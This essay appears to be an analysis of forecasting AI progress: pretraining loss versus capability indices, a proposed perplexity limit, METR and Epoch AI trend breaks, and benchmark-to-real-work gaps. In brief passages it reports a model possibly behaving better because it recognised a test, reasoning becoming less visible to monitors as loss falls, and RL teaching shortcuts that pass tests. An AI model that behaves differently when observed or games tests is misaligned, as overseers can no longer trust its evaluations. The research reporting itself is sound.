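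Loss falls smoothly because it depends on the probability the model gives to every token. A model that raises its probability for the right word from 30% to 35% gets a lower loss, whereas on an exam question it may score nothing until it gives the right answer. This largely explains why scaling laws fit loss so well, and why a developer can predict a large model's loss by training a few small ones. Loss also has more room to improve than a benchmark score, because it can keep falling until only the unpredictable part of the text remains, which is the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

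### From loss to a particular skill

Loss is an average over a body of text, and a given skill may affect only a few of its tokens. Even before reasoning models, estimates of particular benchmark scores were unreliable. Researchers who extrapolated from small training runs to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters came within 2 points on four of eight standard tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Some of this error was noise, since scores on the difficult tests fluctuated between copies of a model saved close together in the same run.

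In 2024 researchers found a more basic reason in the way multiple-choice tests are scored. Loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, but the score also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer 30% and no wrong answer more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it gets the question wrong. The loss on that question has improved from 1.20 to 0.92, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change with scale, and those probabilities fluctuate.

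By December 2025 the problem looked easier to solve. Another group fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. The direct fit also extrapolated better than predicting accuracy from loss, because a two-step prediction compounds the errors of both steps.

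The two findings are compatible, because accuracy on one question can jump even when accuracy over a whole test follows a curve for models built to one recipe. But the curve was also found with the ratio held constant, and it describes models right after pretraining. By the time researchers could do this conversion reasonably well, developers were getting many of their gains from work done after pretraining.

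### Models with the same loss

Kaplan compared both companies' losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The figures below come from his charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
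| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so losses can be compared within a company but not between companies. We can't tell from losses of 0.279 and 0.904, for example, which pretraining was better.

If capability depended on loss alone, two models with equal loss would score the same apart from noise, whatever the shape of the curve relating the two. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points. Epoch AI has estimated that the frontier gains 16.6 points a year on Epoch's own version of the index. At that rate, the gap is about 16 months of progress, which is hard to attribute to noise. The 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be due to noise or better post-training. The larger step came with 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model.

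GPT-4.5 fits the old conversion even less well. It has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so the two models are a counterexample to any rule that lower loss brings higher capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is at least fairly capable, but a mediocre loss doesn't show how much later training has improved a model.

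These comparisons are better evidence of a break than a bend in a trend line is. A bend can appear because the analyst chose the wrong curve, because the test changed, or because of anything else that happened around the same date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight curves to establish whether progress had sped up, and still couldn't separate the effects of heavier RL, larger inference budgets and the use of reasoning tokens, which all arrived within a few months. Comparing models with equal loss doesn't require a curve or depend on release dates. If o1 and GPT-4o share a pretrained base, as their identical losses suggest, then all the differences between them arose after pretraining.

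The comparison does not show which part of that later work caused the gap. The size of the gap also depends on which tests the index includes. If the index gives extra weight to mathematics and programming, which suit RL, 22 points may overstate the difference on other kinds of work.

A rough calculation from two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, shows how big the break was. Between them, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. A forecaster who extended that line would have predicted about 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761, the same line gives 178, close to its actual score of 176.4, so a later check against Astra could easily have missed the break.

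So someone who checked the old line only against Astra would have concluded that nothing had changed, because two errors in opposite directions had roughly cancelled. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to Astra, the score rose another 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. A line through two points is weak evidence of a general relationship, and such a close match must be partly luck.

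Anthropic's models show a milder version of this pattern. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, released in June 2026, the AECI rose about 10 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. From Fable 5 to the strongest internal model of November, it rose about 6.6 points for each 0.01 drop. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This affects comparisons between the companies more than comparisons within either company's series.

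### The faster fall of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months to November, the second line drops by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss of 0.732. METR gives a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

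A faster fall in loss would not by itself change how loss relates to capability. If the relation had held, capability would have grown faster too, but METR sees no break in trend at that date in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index.

Part of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of code. Every model is tested on the same code, so the small sample should do more to make the test unrepresentative than to add noise to the differences between models.

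Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict. If it used 5% fewer tokens for the test code, the loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95 without any change in the model's quality. That rise would offset two years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress before 2026 was faster than it looks, and the ratio of seven is too high. But a change made in 2024 cannot have caused a bend in February 2026.

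Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and has criticised the use of code as the test. Recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their ability to predict code may have improved more than their overall capability. Developers changed their training data throughout the period, so Patel and Han declined to compare models by loss on a fixed text.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models of 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. He used only material from after the models' knowledge cutoffs and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his estimate of how capability relates to loss hardly depended on which mix he used. This makes Ord's point about code less worrying but doesn't fully answer it, because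 some individual data sets agreed less well and OpenAI's chart depends on a single data set, drawn from its own codebase.

Anthropic's losses provide a separate check. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. They then fell to 0.225 for the internal model of November, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice as fast, though far less than seven times. Because the speedup also appears on a different test at a different company, an artefact of OpenAI's code is unlikely to be the full explanation. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and points out that OpenAI's had been relatively flat while Anthropic's kept declining.

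Another explanation, based on that flat period, is that the fall is real but of little use for predicting the future. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a pretrained model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and used computing power it previously couldn't. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

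The catch-up account explains the difference between the two companies better than a sudden change across the whole field. Between GPT-3.5 and Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. A forecaster who thinks 2026 was mostly catching up should expect a yearly fall closer to that than to 0.156. Anthropic's smaller acceleration means there could also be some lasting increase in the pace.

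None of this explains why the capability indices show no matching bend. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, who published it on December 5 in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens as well as in loss, and that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they register both kinds of improvement. In a simplified form:

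capability = gain from lower loss + gain from better use of tokens

At OpenAI, the second term would have accounted for most of the increase in the total in 2024 and 2025, and the first term for most of it in 2026. The total could then rise fairly steadily even as the growth of each term sped up and slowed down. This would explain why the old line fit Astra but not o3. It is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require a measure of how well each model uses its tokens that does not come from the same benchmark scores.

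### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so limiting perplexity also limits the loss.

The case for pretraining loss is that it condenses broad ability into one number, saturates slowly, and may help researchers anticipate abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. Developers can measure it before RL begins, which is useful if some of the danger arises during RL. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Kaplan agrees that loss is a much better indicator of capability than total training compute.

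*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they do not correspond to evaluations anyone can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The lack of a link to evaluations is a serious problem for forecasters. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, but the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

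The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large a step between two limits is. If the unpredictable part of OpenAI's test code sets a floor of 0.6, the drop from Astra's 0.761 to the internal model's 0.732 would have removed 18% of the remaining avoidable loss. With a floor of 0.3, it would have removed only 6%.

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not reflect the effects of RL. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

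He also expects a limit to distort the measure. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a secondary training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. Any of these can make loss look worse without harming the model after RL. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so making it worse costs a developer almost nothing, whereas a company would have to damage its product or lie about it to look worse on a broad capability index. Goodhart's law originally described this kind of problem for regulators, but forecasters would face it too, since losses reported under a limit would no longer mean the same thing as earlier ones.

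Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more RL, which could be more dangerous. He cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together, where a higher score means more misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. He thinks stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, whereas heavy RL magnifies any mistake in how the developer set the rewards, and Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments.

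That evidence is suggestive but thin, since it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan calls it preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. Lower loss also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring improve too, and thinks capping pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the greater danger.

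How much would a limit slow things down? Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate. He fitted

ECI = a + b · loss + c · release date

to the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The coefficient c, the yearly gain at constant loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open frontier as a whole gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would continue with loss frozen. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the closed frontier, which he considers far from given.

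Lucas's warning applies to this figure. Under a limit, developers would move people and compute into RL, which could raise the gain at constant loss above 6.9 points. The gain could also fall if RL soon needs better base models to make further progress. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are unsure how much post-training depends on new pretraining, but find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough to build a superhuman AI researcher from.

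They still support the proposal, though they prefer others. Their example of gaming is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its average loss is infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but harder cases would arise if a company switched to predicting several tokens at a time, or changed its tokenizer, for reasons that might be good. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would deal with the problem of comparing companies.

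They worry more about overhang. Researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods during the limit without using them, and a company that broke the agreement or waited for it to expire could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic progress as well. Even without that restriction, they expect the delay to be worth having, and they see the omission of RL as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one.

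Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index measured after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including results for models the public cannot use.

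## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, or did the yardstick change?

Many forecasts predict capability directly from the date, without using compute or loss. Examples are "the best model gains eight points a year" and "the tasks AI can complete double in length every seven months". Forecasters can use these trends without any disclosures from developers. But a calendar trend combines everything that drives progress, so a change in any driver can break it. The two best-known trends, in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, both seem to have broken in 2024.

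There is good evidence of a real speed-up on programming and mathematics problems with checkable answers, but its size is much less certain. About a third of the acceleration in METR's January 2026 figures appeared only when METR revised its tests. The evidence is also stronger for a one-time jump than for a lasting increase in the yearly rate of progress.

### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In April 2026 Epoch AI used the same theory to build an index from individual mathematics questions, with the chance of a correct answer given by

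P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the ECI equation with single questions in place of whole benchmarks, so θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its sharpness. If a is 1, a model has a 73% chance of success when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty and a 27% chance when it is one unit below. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

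A computer starts with a guess for each ability and difficulty, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Models from different years can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. Suppose an old model took only test A and a new model took only test B. If a third model took both, its two scores show how much harder B is, and so how far the new model is ahead of the old one. An error in the third model's scores would change the estimated gap between the old and new models.

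The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 8 or 15 points a year therefore means little by itself. The evidence that progress sped up is the ratio between the two rates, and that ratio is meaningful only if a point near 120 represents as much progress as a point near 150.

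### From human working time to a horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time people take to complete a task. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so completions in 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

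Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log2(t) = α/β. A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 gets log2(t) = 7, which is a horizon of 128 minutes. The same curve gives it an 80% chance only on tasks of about 26 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon tends to succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same pattern across the data, where a model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83%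 of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than it seems to, and the result depends more on which tasks are chosen.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI first looked for a break in data from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models, 17 set a new record on the index. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to these records, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines met. In the best fit, the break came on April 8, 2024, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it.

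The 90% intervals were wide, 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, so progress could have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured the bent line over a single straight one, by ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. Epoch AI found that METR's horizons had a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

This analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. A gradually steepening curve might have fit the data as well, and it would have implied no break. The April 2026 study therefore compared eight shapes: a single line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five upward curves. The most extreme curve was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

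To choose between them, Epoch AI fitted each shape to the models released up to a given date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, is much like real forecasting because it scores each curve only on later models. A flexible curve therefore gets no credit for fitting old data closely.

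Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four ways it prepared the data, including one that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

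Several of the upward curves did almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The separate lines also have an advantage because they use information that no forecaster had in mid-2024, namely which later models would be reasoning models.

Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026 and found that records set by reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models since GPT-4. The reasoning trend was still linear. By September 1 no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June, although the trend line had reached about 165. That shortfall is within the 90% prediction interval. So far the index's growth looks more like a single speedup followed by a steady rise than continuing acceleration.

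When OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months' progress at the old rate. Extended to June 2026, the reasoning line reaches 162 and the non-reasoning line reaches 144. The initial jump explains about a quarter of that 18-point gap, and the steeper slope explains the rest. The slope therefore matters most for a long forecast, but the evidence for the steeper slope is weaker than the evidence for the jump.

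### A break that came before o1

Epoch AI's first analysis put the break five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The whole 90% interval for the date, from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, also falls before that release. The acceleration seems to have started too early for reasoning models to have caused it. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the break was an artefact or had some other cause.

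Much of the discrepancy could come from requiring the two lines to meet. This rules out a sudden jump, so the fit can only approximate one by starting the steeper line before the jump happens. The effect can be large. When extended backwards, the two lines in the September 2026 update cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A method that forces the lines to meet would therefore tend to find an early date even if nothing had changed until September 2024. Epoch AI's interval doesn't account for this bias, because it came from repeating the same kind of fit on resampled data.

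The first analysis also seems to have misdated a point. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a date of May 2024 and a score of 132.3, four points above GPT-4o, which came out that month. The September 2026 data list two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The first analysis probably attached the later version's score to the earlier date, which would pull the fitted break earlier. The best-fitting break in METR's horizons came in October 2024, which matches the release of o1-preview better.

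Still, the record among non-reasoning models did rise faster after early 2024. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus had raised the record by only 0.3 points. Over the following year it rose by 11.1 points, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines an almost flat year with one nearly as fast as the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The flat year may be due more to OpenAI's early lead than to slow progress in the technology, and the individual scores are uncertain by several points.

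How much reasoning models changed the yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on which earlier period a forecaster treats as normal. If non-reasoning models would have kept improving by 11 points a year, reasoning models raised the rate by only about a quarter, rather than more than doubling it. But even at 11 points a year, non-reasoning models would have reached only about 152 by June 2026, more than 10 points below Fable 5, so reasoning models made a large difference either way.

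### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but they cover different periods and use different tasks.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months (about 213 days) | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, old tests | 109 days | 10-fold |
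| January 2026, models since 2024, revised tests | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, newer and harder tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The change was not obvious at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that AI time horizons doubled around every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought a large increase in RL might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

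The January revision, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, is the best evidence that the apparent speed-up is an artefact of measurement. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise between runs, and less to the move to new testing software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. The revision re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old data.

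Revising the tests made progress between the same two models look faster. On the old tests, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or one doubling every 188 days. On the revised tests, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, or one doubling every 148 days.

Changing the testing software can also change individual models' results. When METR ran the old tasks on the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences of about a third are within METR's wide intervals for each model, but someone comparing two neighbouring models could easily mistake a difference of that size for a trend.

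Even so, about two-thirds of the acceleration had already appeared on the old tests, and the other third appeared only with the revision. METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time was 196 days on both the old and the revised data, or 1.9 doublings a year. The rate since 2024 was 3.4 doublings a year on the old tests and 4.1 on the revised ones. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% acceleration also used the old horizons, so the revision cannot have caused it.

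After the January revision, some observers expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large share of training compute. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is longer than January's 89 days, but it is not good evidence of a slowdown, because January's change of tasks alone had moved the estimate by about as much. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. A rise to 27 hours in 20 months is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This check is crude because the tasks differ, but the result is still well below seven months.

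The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

### Can any scale show acceleration?

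Gregory Lewis objects more generally that no measure of general capability has equal intervals. He accepts test scores as a guide to ranking, but not to the size of differences. He argues that this is a problem for claims of acceleration because they require comparing the sizes of two improvements.

Suppose three models come out a year apart with abilities of 0, 1 and 3. The second year's gain is twice the first, so progress seems to have accelerated. Relabeling the abilities as 0, 1 and 2 keeps the models in the same order but removes the acceleration. If the tests can establish only the order, the data cannot show which labels are right.

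Item response theory gives a reason to prefer one set. It assumes that success on every question follows the same kind of S-curve, which gives each unit of ability a fixed meaning. On a question with a = 1, one extra unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, wherever the model starts. If the question has a difficulty of 0, the three models succeed 50%, 73% and 95% of the time. The first improvement multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the second by 7.4, so the second is larger by this measure.

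Lewis's objection still applies, because equal changes in odds need not matter equally. If a system tries to make scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few could transform the world, while raising the success rate after that would matter much less. A forecaster cannot tell from the scale which steps matter most. The ECI slope can help forecast future ECI scores, but an acceleration in the index does not establish that the outcomes people care about are accelerating too.

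This objection weakens the evidence for a steeper slope more than the evidence for an initial jump. In December 2024 Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI released the full version of o1. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini set the record for non-reasoning models with 135.2, while o1 scored 142.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Stretching the scale would not change the order of the scores, so o1 would still rank above Gemini, and above GPT-4.5, which came out the following February. That shows a real advantage for reasoning models. The claim that the yearly rate more than doubled also depends on the scale being spaced correctly.

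Lewis also points out that people choose benchmarks to suit current models. A test that every model fails or every model passes is little use for comparing them, so designers write questions that current models can partly solve. They may also prefer subjects in which progress seems likely. If the tests added since 2024 over-represent work that suits reasoning models, those models' gains on an index of all tests will look larger than their gains on work in general. Nobody has measured how much of the acceleration this explains.

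Measuring task length in hours does not solve the problem. Four hours is always twice two hours, but doubling the length of a task need not always require the same improvement in AI. Fithian compared METR's published horizons with a capability score calculated from the same results but without a unit of time. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore much closer to an index like the ECI than its axis in hours makes it appear, and Lewis's objection applies to both.

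The same result shows that the flat stretch Fithian found from 2 to 30 minutes cannot explain much of the acceleration in METR's published trend, which Fithian does not dispute. Frontier models crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4 and o1, and easy progress there could have looked like an acceleration. But METR's straight-line assumption largely smooths out the stretch, and the published horizons closely follow the underlying capability score.

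The close match may not continue for longer tasks. Fithian warns that the relation between human time and difficulty could become unusually flat or steep beyond the current range, and that checks that assume a straight line would miss this change. A forecaster who projects horizons of weeks or months assumes that the relation holds where nobody has tested it.

### Errors in the human times

The other obvious weak point in METR's method is its use of human working times. METR treats the average time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

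The doubling time still moved by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor k only moves the trend up or down:

log2(k · horizon) = log2(k) + log2(horizon)

The slope and the doubling time stay the same. The drop from 196 days to 109 is 44%, several times larger than any change in the reanalysis. Therefore, ordinary errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the acceleration.

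An error that grows with task length could affect the slope of the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished faster than typical experts. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the measured time horizons of recent models would be too low. If the times for short tasks are right but hours-long tasks should count as twice as long, a measured rise from 4 minutes to 4 hours would really be a rise from 4 minutes to 8 hours. That would be 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, making the doubling time about 14% shorter. This bias would mean that METR had underestimated progress, so it does not support the view that the speed-up is a measurement artefact.

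The January revision showed that a different choice of tasks gives a different trend. The reanalysis doesn't address this problem, because it kept METR's tasks and changed only the times attached to them.

### The acceleration outside coding and mathematics

Both sides can agree that the acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found it on three measures, all of which concentrate on those fields. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

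The acceleration may not extend to all programming. On WeirdML, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line fit progress best, rather than one that steepens. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the acceleration may depend on giving models the tools and repeated attempts they trained with.

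However, WeirdML is weak evidence against a general speed-up. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and the first set of predictions started in January 2025, when o1 was already out. With so little earlier data, the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at very different time horizons. Those results show that capability was growing there too, but they are not evidence that growth sped up in 2024. A forecast about legal work or management that uses the faster slope since 2024 assumes that the speedup in software and mathematics also applies to that work.

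## Does success on benchmark tasks carry over to real work?

The speed-up is best documented in software, where forecasters often also use benchmark scores to predict how well agents will do useful work. When people tested agents in open-source projects and inside AI companies, the agents did much worse on real work than their scores suggested, even though many benchmark tasks come from real programming projects. There is far less evidence that this gap has changed over time, because hardly anyone measured it before 2025.

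### What a benchmark task leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems that people reported and fixed in open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives the problem description and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a change to the code. The change counts as a success if it passes two sets of automated tests, one that the original code failed and one that it already passed.

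A programmer working on the actual project can ask whoever wrote a vague problem description what they meant. She knows why the code looks the way it does, and a colleague will read her change and may ask for revisions. OpenAI notes that people often discussed these problems at length, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always fit together as an isolated task. Some tests are also too strict because they were written to check one particular change rather than every correct solution. An automatic score can therefore be too low as well as too high.

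To measure this difference for its own tasks, METR rated the longer ones on 16 features that make work messy, such as whether the situation changes while someone is working and whether a mistake can be undone. The average task had about 3 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas METR's researchers thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messiest half of the original tasks. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, so messiness seemed to lower performance without slowing its growth. That result covers only tasks with up to 8 of the features, and much of the work forecasters care about has more.

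### Why training on checkable tasks can widen the gap

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run can involve an enormous number of attempts. Automated tests score an attempt within seconds at little cost, while an experienced reviewer can judge only a few changes a day. Training therefore optimizes most strongly for whatever the tests cover. A model isn't rewarded for writing readable code, or for noticing that a request made no sense, unless someone builds that into the reward.

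For code, the chance that a change is usable can be written as

P(usable) = P(passes tests) × P(acceptable to a reviewer, given that it passes)

Suppose training raises the share of changes that pass the tests from 40% to 80%, while the share of passing changes that are usable stays at 50%. Usable changes then rise from 20% to 40% of the total, and the gap between score and usefulness doubles from 20 points to 40. The score still converts to usefulness at the same rate, because half of the passing changes are usable. Training could lower that rate by teaching shortcuts that pass the tests without solving the problem, or raise it if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

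In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems and 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. These scores are little evidence of what caused the gap, because the research tasks may have been harder for people as well as for models.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks without quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested.

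If every model scores zero, the result is hard to use in a forecast because it can't show whether newer models are getting closer to succeeding. It would also help to know how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so performance on such work is rising from a low level.

### Code that passes the tests

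METR tested the second factor in the equation directly. It recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to add them to the project. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them.

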